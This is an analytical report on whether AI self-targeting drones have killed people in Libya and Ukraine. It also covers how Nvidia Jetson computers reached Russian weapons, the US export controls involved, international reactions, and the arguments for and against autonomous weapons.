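The next paragraph of the panel's report mentions "significant casualties," but the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air defense systems. Crews may well have died too. The panel says armed drones and autonomous weapons defeated the systems together, so even these losses can't be attributed to a drone that chose its own target.

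The usual date for the attacks, March 2020, is also uncertain, and they could have happened at any time that spring. The panel placed the attacks on the convoys after the government announced its offensive on March 27. In its list of weapons that had reached Libya, the panel gave May 27 as the date it identified the Kargu-2.

It is also unclear whether the Kargu-2 acted autonomously. KPBS (2021), a public radio station in San Diego, reported that people can also operate the drone manually, so an attack by one doesn't show that software picked the target. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously at all, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM had good reason to play down the drone's abilities after it appeared in a UN report on embargo violations. But companies that sell drones also have a reason to exaggerate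 their autonomy, and the UN panel may have based some of its description on such claims.

The case is still widely used in teaching and debate. The International Committee of the Red Cross included the passage in its online casebook on the laws of war, under the title *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The case is a good starting point for discussing what the law should require, whether or not the Kargu-2 killed anyone.

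Besides the Kargu-2, the panel's list includes another self-targeting weapon, a radar-hunting Harpy that the panel identified on April 6, 2020. Autonomous weapons without AI were much older than the Libyan case. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, told Live Science that the possible novelty in Libya was "autonomous weapons incorporating artificial intelligence."

### Ukraine's drones in 2023

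In early 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step" and predicted great potential for them within six months, according to the Associated Press article *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots*.

In October of that year, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had used autonomous attack drones. The Ukrainian company that makes the Saker Scout quadcopter told the magazine that its drones had found and attacked targets without human help, though only on a small scale. The drones were meant to attack vehicles such as tanks, not soldiers on foot. An attack on an occupied tank can easily kill its crew, but the magazine did not identify anyone who had died or any particular strike that outsiders could check.

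Later research gives some reason for doubt. In a study for CSIS in early 2025, Bondar found no real autonomy on the battlefield. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers and others, and concludes that no weapon had yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. One interviewee, a drone developer with the call sign Walrus, said that both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely.

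These findings don't disprove the company's claim. Researchers who were asking what armies normally use could easily have missed a few experimental flights in 2023, but the only known witness to those flights was selling the drone.

### The ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

The best candidate for an earlier killing is a Ukrainian test from around mid-2024. It became public on June 10, 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, craigssmith describes him as a gaming entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up.

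Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarizes Kokhanovskyy's account, in which Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting they called Terminator mode. The drones searched an area for targets and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no connection to a pilot and sent back no video.

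The Ukrainians had no video from the drones, so they sent piloted drones afterward to see what had been hit, and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck." Some later accounts are more exact. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), for example, changed "a couple of soldiers" to two.

A body count taken after the test is weak evidence of what killed the soldiers, because artillery, mines and piloted drones were constantly killing soldiers in Chasiv Yar, one of the most fiercely contested towns on the front. Pictures of the same spot from shortly before and after the test could largely settle the question, but none appear to be public. No published account names the two soldiers, if there were two.

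Kokhanovskyy also stands to benefit if people believe his story about drones that leave "everything dead." He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only for the last step, and he thinks Ukraine should loosen its rules on autonomous targeting.

Still, there are reasons to believe Kokhanovskyy's account. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and he described something that Ukraine's own rules seem to forbid, which would be an awkward thing to make up in front of his government. He also claimed only modest results. Ten drones destroyed one truck and killed a couple of men, and an invented success would probably have been more impressive.

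It is not entirely clear what the rules forbid. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on drones that autonomously target humans in the final stage of an attack. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, describes a broader ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. Read literally, the broader ban would prohibit ordinary last-mile guidance, which Ukraine uses openly, so the narrower one is more plausible. Under either ban, the government had little reason to confirm the test, and Mako writes that it hasn't and probably won't.

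Even the date of the test is uncertain. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places it about two years earlier, "during the Ukrainian counteroffensive." Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by the middle of 2024 the Russians were attacking Chasiv Yar. Either the mention of a counteroffensive is a mistake or the test happened about a year earlier than most reports say.

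The same article raises the possibility that this wasn't the only such flight. Roman Svitan, a military expert and flight instructor, explained that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses its connection, not a type of drone. If that is how Ukrainian units use it, jamming could have triggered it on other missions, and a drone might have killed someone without its crew finding out. But the article also says such technology isn't widely used, and Tom's Hardware describes the flight near Chasiv Yar as a one-off.

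Mako's article appeared on August 17, one week before the Times published its investigation. He wrote that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. He also explained that confirmation is difficult because a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, leaving little to examine after it explodes. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were unusually lucky that some of the drones failed to explode.

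### The V2U and the markets

The V2U is the only earlier drone that could disprove Bondar's claim as worded, because it is Russian and has reportedly attacked civilians. UNITED24 Media reported in May 2025 that a new Russian drone with AI-guided optics, apparently the V2U, had first appeared in limited strikes on the northeastern city of Sumy that February. By May it was flying on several parts of the front.

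In September 2025, several Ukrainian outlets reported that V2Us were searching for targets with no communication link and had attacked groups of people, including at markets. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects six of these articles. The articles appeared within days of one another, and three name Beskrestnov in their headlines by his nickname, Flash, so all six may be repeating his report.

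The OECD entry lists both death and injury as types of harm. Software wrote the entry, though, and the article summaries in it mention attacks and injuries but no particular person who died. A search of the database for deaths from autonomous drones will return this case, but the entry shows only that Ukrainian media reported attacks on crowds.

An attack on a market crowd could kill someone, but proving that a V2U did so autonomously would require the date and place of the attack, the name of a victim, and wreckage from that drone. Some V2Us carried a modem and may have had an operator's help, so without the wreckage nobody can tell whether software or a person aimed the drone at the market.

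Bondar knew the V2U well from her April 2026 study for CSIS, which covered the attack by seven V2Us that had left their planned mission. Four months later, she still called the July 6 strike the first documented case of civilian deaths. She had presumably seen no proof that a V2U had killed a civilian, though "documented" leaves open the possibility that one had.

### Fedorov on the tests in Crimea

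In mid-June 2026, Fedorov, by then defense minister, said "the next step" was for cheap drones to search for targets and destroy them, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026). He had used almost the same words more than three years earlier.

Six weeks later, after President Zelenskyy had fired him, Fedorov said in a July 30 interview that Ukraine was already testing a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. The interview appears in Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026). Fedorov said Ukraine had tested the drone, in Kramer's words, "in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea," but was not mass-producing it.

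The two statements are compatible, since a few trial strikes don't mean that an army has been equipped with the weapon. As a recent defense minister, Fedorov was also much better placed to know than Kokhanovskyy. But he had something to gain from promoting the weapon, because he named companies working on it among those he might join.

Kramer's account of the interview doesn't give the dates of the strikes or say what they hit. Some of them may have come before July 6. If the targets were radars, aircraft or fuel depots, the tests might not have broken the rule against autonomous attacks on people.

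Meduza writes that no deaths from these strikes have been reported. Gizmodo makes the stronger claim that the tests caused no civilian casualties. Neither explains how anyone could know whether there were casualties, and Russia controls access to the places where the drones came down.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Main source | Who or what it hit | Deaths shown? | Autonomy shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
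| Kargu-2, Libya, spring 2020 | UN Panel of Experts on Libya | Haftar's convoys and troops, perhaps | No | No; the maker denies it |
| Saker Scout, Ukraine, 2023 | The manufacturer | Russian vehicles | No | Claimed by the manufacturer |
| Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | Kokhanovskyy | Russian soldiers and a truck | Claimed, without names or pictures | Claimed by one person |
| V2U, Ukraine, 2025 | Beskrestnov and Ukrainian media | Groups of people, including at markets | No | Likely for later versions |
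| Ukrainian drone, Crimea, by July 2026 | Fedorov | Not public | No | Claimed by a former minister |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 6, 2026 | Ukrainian officials, through the Times | A wall near a gas station | Yes, three named civilians | Fairly well, but outsiders haven't examined the software |

The Zaporizhzhia case stands out mainly because there is no doubt about who the three victims were or which strike killed them. Officials reported the attack the same day, weeks before the wider public heard about the AI. The evidence of autonomy is also better than in the other cases, though by a smaller margin, because it includes intact drones that reporters photographed and a computer that Ukrainian experts say they could read.

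### Which claim survives?

The July 6 strike appears to be the first documented case in which a drone that uses AI to choose its own target killed civilians. This is the strongest claim the evidence supports. It is slightly broader than Bondar's, which covers only Russian drones, because there is no documented earlier case involving a Ukrainian, Turkish or other drone of this kind. The claim still depends on the Ukrainian officials having read the drone's software correctly.

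The claim that this was the first such killing has to be limited to civilians because of the test near Chasiv Yar. The evidence for that test is too weak to call it the first killing, but it is specific enough that it can't be ignored. Saying that no self-targeting drone had killed anyone before July 2026 assumes that Kokhanovskyy was lying or mistaken.

The word "documented" is just as important. Russia had been testing autonomous Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia for about two months by then, and drones were killing people in the region throughout that time. On July 3, for example, a drone killed an employee at a post office in the city. Nothing connects that drone to the tests, but investigators can't examine the wreckage of every drone that comes down in Zaporizhzhia. An autonomous drone could have killed someone earlier whose death officials attributed to an ordinary one.

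The answer also depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. If the term covers anything that selects and strikes a target without further human action, mines qualify, and the first killing took place well over a century ago. If the weapon must fly, the Harpy and other radar-hunting weapons qualify, and they are decades old. The earliest serious date is 2020 only if the weapon must use AI to recognize its target.

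A stricter definition would also require that the software selected the person who died. The Zaporizhzhia strike would not qualify, because the drone was most likely looking for propane tanks and killed three people when it hit a wall near them. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar were reportedly sent to kill whatever they found, including soldiers. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, his test was much closer to what most people imagine when they hear that a machine decided to kill someone.

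Two cases could be considered the first. The Ukrainian test may have been the first time a drone's software picked out people and killed them, but the only evidence is one man's account and what other drones' cameras showed afterward. The Russian strike has named victims and physical evidence, but the software was probably not aiming at them. A headline about "the first killer AI drone" combines the software's reported choice of human targets in the Ukrainian test with the stronger evidence from the Russian strike.

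### Cases since July 2026

No later killing by a self-targeting drone appears to be publicly documented as of early December 2026. An attack on another gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 9 killed one person, but no source has identified the drone as autonomous. On September 4, Lenta.ru relayed Beskrestnov's remarks that Molniya drones were using AI to find and hit targets, but its summary mentioned no deaths.

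The most detailed recent study of Russia's work on autonomous weapons is the Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), which the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN published in late November. It traces the companies and scientists behind guidance systems for jet-powered drones and cruise missiles, including a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology named on patents for automatically recognizing military equipment. According to the study, Ukrainian intelligence reports that drones and cruise missiles able to search for and select their own targets have already appeared. That is evidence of what the weapons can do, but it doesn't establish that one has killed anyone in an attack where it selected the target itself.

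It is still unclear whether the drones that struck Kyiv on December 2 chose their own targets, and finding out may take time. The first public report that the Zaporizhzhia drone had no pilot came seven weeks after the deaths, and Kokhanovskyy spoke about his test only after about two years. If a self-targeting drone killed someone this autumn, the public may not learn of it until well into 2027.

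## How did an Nvidia computer end up in a Russian drone?

No one has publicly traced how the Jetson Orin computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones reached Russia. The modules cost a few hundred dollars, and the Times reported that a circuit board was stamped "Made in China." Analysts cited by dev.ua say Russia buys the modules through networks of intermediaries. They are very likely right, but no published invoice or customs record links a seller to any of these drones.

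The "Made in China" stamp shows where a factory built the board, but not who bought it or in which country. A Jetson module is a small card that plugs into a larger circuit board, called a carrier board, which has connectors for power and a camera. Many Chinese companies make carrier boards. The Jetson in Russia's V2U drone, for example, came in hardware from the Chinese company Leetop, according to TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer*.

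### Nvidia's statement

Nvidia issued a statement in August 2026, after Ukraine announced it had found a Jetson Orin in a cruise missile. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* prints it in full. The company called the modules consumer-grade products it sells to students, developers and startups. It said they are not available in Russia or designed for military purposes, and that many resellers offer used ones. Nvidia also said "we cannot track products after they are sold," but that it would take "appropriate action" if it found a customer violating US export controls.

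Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales there in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. The model in the missile came out a year later, so it can't be left over from when Nvidia still sold to Russia.

The emphasis on used modules is less convincing. According to Dovhaniuk, in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, Ukraine's database of weapon parts dates the missile's module to March 2025, while HotHardware gives October 2025. Either way, the module went from the factory to a Russian missile and then to a Ukrainian laboratory within 17 months. It could have had another owner in that time, but it is simpler to suppose that someone bought it new.

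In 2025, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that if any Jetson distributor violated export controls, "we will cut off their supply."

Armies are among the customers for computers built around these modules. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists one for military command, communications and surveillance systems that contains the Jetson AGX Orin, a larger module from the same line. Another company designed that computer, so it doesn't contradict Nvidia's statement about the modules' purpose, but it does show that the line is good enough for military work.

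### Earlier finds in Russian weapons

Ukraine's defense intelligence agency runs War & Sanctions, an online database of foreign parts in Russian weapons. Its entry *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001*, dated June 27, 2025, lists a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit in a version of the Geran-2, Russia's name for the Shahed-136 attack drone. A developer kit is a module with a carrier board, ready for a student or engineer to plug in. Companies that build robots in large numbers normally buy bare modules instead, which suggests that the kit was bought at retail, perhaps for an experimental version of the drone.

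The missile is the S-71M Monokhrom, which Russia's Su-57 fighter can launch. HotHardware gives it a range of 300 kilometers and a 250-kilogram warhead. Levytska (2026) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* that the agency announced the find on August 12, 2026. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

| Weapon | Computer | Made public |
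|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin in Leetop hardware | By mid-2025 |
| Geran-2, version MS001 | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | June 2025 |
| S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX 16 GB | August 12, 2026 |
| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin | August 24, 2026 |

The Molniya was the last of the four drones for which there was good evidence of a Jetson. In July 2026 TechRadar described the claim that it carried one as speculation and noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed the chip. A month later Nvidia largely settled the question by identifying the Jetson in the Times photographs.

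### How much does Russia depend on commercial parts?

The Jetson is one of many foreign parts in Russian weapons. Ukraine has found more than 5,000 foreign components in more than 200 weapon systems, TechRadar reports. Officials showed diplomats some of them, including the missile's Jetson and a navigation unit with parts from Texas Instruments and the Japanese company TDK.

Russia also uses the same parts in different weapons. The Monokhrom uses the same Chinese camera as the jet-powered Geran-4 drone, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). Reuse speeds up development because engineers can apply what they learned about a camera or computer in one weapon to the next. It also means losing one supplier could cause problems for several weapons at once.

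Most of the V2U's parts come from China, including its motor, satellite navigation module, rangefinder and storage drive. United24 Media reports that the drone's light sensor is from Sony in Japan and one of its relays is from TE Connectivity in Ireland.

Russia therefore doesn't need a leading AI industry or its own advanced chips to build a self-targeting drone. Dubow argues that Russia lags behind in the most advanced AI models but has become a leader in military uses of machine learning by investing in narrow applications. Software that finds propane tanks is a very narrow application. "Leader" may be too strong, given that the drone hit a wall, but the basic point is right. An object detector for a few kinds of target can run on a computer that a student can afford, and the skills needed to train one are common.

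### What US export rules cover

The United States has separate rules for Russia and for powerful AI chips, and the public debate often mixes them up.

Since 2022, exporters have needed a license to send Russia anything on the Commerce Department's control list, which covers many ordinary computers and chips as well as advanced ones. The department normally denies applications. The rule also covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so assembly in China doesn't exempt a product. TechSpot reports that the U.S. government has also blacklisted hundreds of Russian buyers.

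The rules for data-center chips mainly concern China, and they depend on how powerful a chip is. The thresholds the department set in October 2023 use a score called total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license, and lower thresholds, starting at 1,600, apply to some densely packed data-center chips.

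Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. HotHardware puts the missile's Jetson at up to 157 trillion, for a score of at most 157 × 8 = 1,256, which is below every threshold. The true score is lower, because the advertised speed relies on a shortcut that the rules don't count.

HotHardware says Washington doesn't typically restrict such modules, which is true of sales to most countries but not to Russia. A shop in Shenzhen can usually buy a Jetson legally. Sending it on to Russia breaks US rules, but by then the module is in China, where American inspectors have little power.

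### What is known about the trade routes?

TechSpot comes closest to describing the route. It reports that smugglers relabel Nvidia products as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey. It cites an estimate by US investigators that about $17 million worth of Nvidia hardware got through in 2023.

That figure covers all Nvidia products, so it doesn't show how many Jetsons Russia has. But putting them in drones is cheap. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives a price of $249 for the module in the V2U. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. At that price, modules for all of them would have cost about $550,000, plus whatever the smugglers charged, and without their retail boxes they would have fit in the trunk of a car.

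Investigators have used trade records to map similar routes for other parts. Kharon's *Russian drone update* examines the suppliers of SMT-Aylogik, a Russian importer. One of them, the Chinese company New Idea Guangzhou Technology, sent it more than 1,900 shipments between February 2022 and August 2023, including components from major American and European brands. The US Treasury later sanctioned New Idea.

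In a joint investigation, The Insider examined customs data while Nordsint (2026) posed as a Russian customer and told Chinese manufacturers that it wanted parts for military use. They found a network of companies willing to sell critical drone components anyway. China has banned such sales to both Russia and Ukraine since 2023.

A third investigation, by two human rights and anti-corruption groups, covered more than 180,000 customs records. It identified 141 Western companies whose parts ended up in Russian military aircraft, according to Hunterbrook Media's *How Western Tech Powers Russia’s War Against Ukrainian Civilians*. The investigation also linked parts to specific attacks.

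None of the three investigations is known to have traced a Jetson to a Molniya. United24 Media names one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers for the V2U, but doesn't identify them as the source of its computer. The three investigations do establish that there is trade of the kind analysts suspect, and that sellers make little effort to hide it.

### Could anyone stop the supply?

Checks on resellers would be the simplest remedy. Nvidia can require its distributors to find out who is placing a large order and to forbid resale to Russia. The European Union has required a similar ban on resale in export contracts for certain sensitive goods since March 2024. Such checks could catch a new company that tries to order 500 modules. They would be much less effective against someone who buys ten at a time from different shops, and would have almost no effect on the used market.

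The modules that Ukraine recovers could make these checks more effective. Manufacturers commonly record which distributor received which serial numbers, so Nvidia may be able to identify the first buyer of a recovered module even if it can't track where the module went afterward. If several came from the same distributor, investigators could examine that distributor next. Tracing modules this way would not burden ordinary customers. Nvidia does not appear to have said publicly whether it has tried to trace the computers from Zaporizhzhia.

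Pressure on transit countries has a mixed record. Sanctions on a trader often come after the goods have arrived, as they did with New Idea, and the trader's owners can start another company. Banks are harder to replace, and since December 2023 the United States has threatened to sanction foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. This gives a bank in Hong Kong or Istanbul a strong reason to refuse a suspicious transfer, but a payment for a few boxes of hobby computers may not look suspicious.

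Nvidia already has a way to check the location of some of its products. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require cloud computing companies outside the United States that specialize in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify where their chips are. It covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Checking on a data-center chip is fairly easy because it stays in one building with a permanent network connection, which the autonomous Molniya doesn't have.

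A lock might work better than tracking. Nvidia could sell Jetsons that don't start until their owner activates them online. A smuggler could activate them in Shenzhen before shipping them, but that would at least leave a record of when and where each module was first used. A monthly check would be harder to get around, but it would also disable robots on farms and in mines without internet, and skilled engineers might remove the lock anyway.

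Victims could also sue. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas over parts found in Russian missiles and drones, accusing them of failing to keep the parts out of Russia. No similar suit against Nvidia over the July 6 strike appears to be public.

Such a suit would be hard to win. The families would have to show that Nvidia was careless and that its carelessness led to the deaths, which is difficult when nobody knows how the computer got to Russia. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly shown that they aided illegal sales by dealers. Gun makers have a special legal protection that chip makers lack, so the comparison is imperfect. Even an unsuccessful suit could force a company to hand over its sales records, which might reveal more about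 the computer's route than anything published so far.

### The case against tighter controls

Opponents of tighter controls can argue that Russia would switch to another cheap computer and that the controls would hurt students, researchers and robot makers. The second point is strong, because Russia needs a few thousand modules and can pay smugglers, whereas a university laboratory would have to wait for a license or do without.

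Russian weapon designers have put Jetsons in at least four weapons although they could easily have bought Chinese computers, which suggests that they see some advantage in Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) points out that robot makers who give up the Jetson would have to revise their software, adapt their AI models and retest everything, and that Chinese alternatives may be less powerful. Russian weapon designers would have the same problems.

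How much harm a switch would do depends on the weapon. A missile that has to recognize many kinds of target at high speed needs a powerful computer, but its builders can afford to pay smugglers a high price. Price matters more for a Molniya, because paying $500 instead of $249 for a computer adds a great deal to the cost of such a cheap drone. But a drone that only has to find propane tanks could probably use a weaker computer.

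Even the much stricter controls on data-center chips don't stop smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen, among other routes. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which 400 restricted chips went to China within a few months, and another in which prosecutors accuse a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro of a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. He has pleaded not guilty. If smugglers can move servers of that value, they can also move parcels of hobby computers. A general license requirement for Jetsons would probably burden civilian users more than Russia. Checking bulk orders and tracing serial numbers would burden civilian users very little.

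### Washington after August 2026

The day after the Times published its investigation, IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about how the company monitors where its products go. The committee's Democratic staff mentioned the three deaths of July 6 in their statement. Warren did not identify the computers or suggest how they had reached Russia.

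Huang did testify, on December 3, but by then Washington was mainly concerned with China. In a November 11 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the government to preserve its records on exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China. They pointed to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of the chips and was reportedly under investigation for diverting them. Later that month the government restricted remote access to advanced chips, closing a loophole that Chinese companies had used, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Congress was also considering controls on exports of advanced chips to China as part of its annual policy legislation, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

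The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the December hearing by citing "troubling reports" that smugglers and middlemen were diverting advanced American chips to Chinese-owned companies (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said his company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

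EconoTimes, a small financial news site, reported on November 30 that US officials were considering tighter export rules for the Jetson line, including the Orin, but had not decided which models to cover, if any. It linked the plan to robots and China's access to chips, not Russian drones. Any such rule would probably come from the Commerce Department. The Senate committee wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to appear on December 17 and has authorized a subpoena in case he refuses.

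## How did people respond, and what is the case for and against such weapons?

Col. Serhiy Minaiev, who defends Zaporizhzhia against these drones, had the most alarmed Ukrainian reaction. He told Kramer that they were "a risk for the whole world" and predicted that in a few years people would be living in a "Terminator" movie. "Machines are making decisions to strike," he said. Serhii Beskrestnov's posts before the deaths were more practical and dealt mainly with how the drones worked and why detectors missed them.

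Minaiev's warning appeared in the Times article itself, not in response to it. In the following two weeks, the UN human rights chief condemned the killings. The UN and the Red Cross also jointly appealed for new rules, without mentioning the strike.

### The UN and the Red Cross

On August 25, the day after the article, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned in a joint appeal that the world was very near "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines." The appeal, which the ICRC published in full, does not name Russia or Ukraine.

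The timing was probably a coincidence. The two leaders were renewing an October 2023 appeal, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, and the CCW's experts were about to meet in Geneva to finish their draft. Two large organizations are also unlikely to agree on a text overnight. The Red Cross rarely accuses a government in public because it needs access to prisoners and civilians on both sides of a war.

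Officials at that day's press briefing seemed to disagree about whether anyone was using such weapons. The UN's account, UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls*, mentions "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield. An Associated Press article in Fortune, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), says the two organizations had not confirmed any battlefield use. But Larson's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on arms, telling reporters that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield."

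Gisel was using a broad definition that includes older weapons such as the radar-hunting Harpy, so he was not necessarily confirming the reports about AI drones. Larson adds that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people, but the software was most likely looking for propane tanks, so the strike is not such a case and did not cross the red line that Guterres and Spoljaric described.

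Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on September 7 that he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026), a reprint of the UN's news report. He said this had happened "last month," but the strike was in July and the Times article appeared in August. AFP's Japanese service explicitly connected his remarks to the Times investigation and the July 6 strike.

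Türk also backed an urgent ban on weapons that can kill "without human involvement." On June 15, three weeks before the strike, he told the same council that the UN had warned against lethal autonomous weapons for years and that "this reality is now upon us," according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*.

The Red Cross wants a narrower ban than Türk's words suggest. Gisel stressed that it seeks to ban only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict. As far as anyone knows, the Zaporizhzhia drone does not belong to the first group. Whether it belongs to the second depends on how well its crew could foresee what it would do near the gas station, which nobody outside Russia knows.

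### Rights groups, analysts and Moscow

Rights groups had campaigned for a treaty for years and continued after the article appeared. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch addressed the CCW experts on September 1 but did not mention the strike. In her statement, published by Human Rights Watch as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she asked states to keep several requirements in their draft, including limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and a way to deactivate the weapon. She also wanted a ban on systems that target people. The autonomous Molniya has no radio link, so its crew could not have deactivated it after launch.

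On November 12, shortly before the treaty conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed." A program director at Amnesty International said the same day that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat," according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026).

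Independent analysts, including Kateryna Bondar, were more interested in what the strike showed about Russia's abilities. Dubow was surprised by the achievement because Russia had damaged its own AI industry. He argues that Russia's invasion of Crimea isolated its academics just as modern AI was taking off, and that the full-scale invasion of Ukraine then drove many technology workers abroad.

Neither the Kremlin nor Russia's defense ministry is known to have responded to the Times article. On July 1, five days before the deaths, the Russian outlet Life.ru mocked Beskrestnov in a headline that used the Ukrainian word for "bad" to describe how the new drones made him feel.

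Silence is convenient for Russia, because denying the attack on the gas station would draw attention to it, and admitting it would lead people to ask why the Russian army was testing a weapon over a city.

### The case against

Kramer reports that opponents expect self-targeting drones to make more mistakes than people do, for example by failing to tell civilians from combatants. Gisel explained at the briefing that this is hard for a machine because, after the weapon's launch, civilians may enter the area, or a soldier may surrender or be wounded, which makes attacking that soldier illegal. An object detector can learn to recognize a uniform, but whether a person is a lawful target often depends on what that person is doing. For example, a man lying still in a trench may be wounded, asleep or waiting to shoot.

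Opponents also worry about predictability. Gisel said that as the AI in weapons becomes more complex, operators may find its behavior harder to understand and predict. This is also a legal problem, because commanders can hardly weigh the expected harm to civilians if they don't know what the weapon is likely to hit.

A different objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Guterres has long called it "morally repugnant" for machines to take lives without human control. Campaigners also speak of "digital dehumanisation" (UN Geneva, 2025), meaning that software treats people as data to sort and act on. A 2025 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law school makes a similar argument about dignity and discrimination. In *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lead author Docherty predicts that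 police and border guards will use such systems too.

One can reply that killing people with an artillery shell doesn't respect them either. Opponents answer that someone decided to fire the shell and could have considered the people it might kill. The two sides disagree about whether a killing is worse because no human chose the victim, which no test of the software could settle.

Another question is who will have these weapons. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the UN disarmament office in Geneva, told reporters that autonomous functions were becoming cheaper and easier to add to existing weapons. The Molniya is a strong example, since its builders apparently made a very cheap drone autonomous with a computer sold to students.

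### The case for

Defenders compare self-targeting weapons with shells and unguided bombs, which fall without detecting what they are about to hit. Kramer writes that some experts consider weapons with AI safer for this reason, even if the AI's decisions are imperfect, and would eventually require its use. He does not name these experts, but others have made similar arguments under their own names.

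Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target. Arkin has also supported a moratorium until the technology is good enough. The US government told the CCW in a 2018 working paper that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril and profits from selling such systems, has said there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armor.

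Attackers must already choose the feasible means that endanger civilians least. If there were good evidence that a self-targeting weapon was safer for civilians than artillery, an army that had both might therefore have to use the self-targeting weapon whenever either could do the job.

Another argument for such weapons is purely military. Stepanenko's 2025 study for the Institute for the Study of War lists faster decisions, fewer human errors in identifying targets, resistance to jamming and less need for pilots among the possible benefits. Of these, only fewer human errors would directly protect civilians, and an army could want the other benefits even if the software made more mistakes than the army's pilots.

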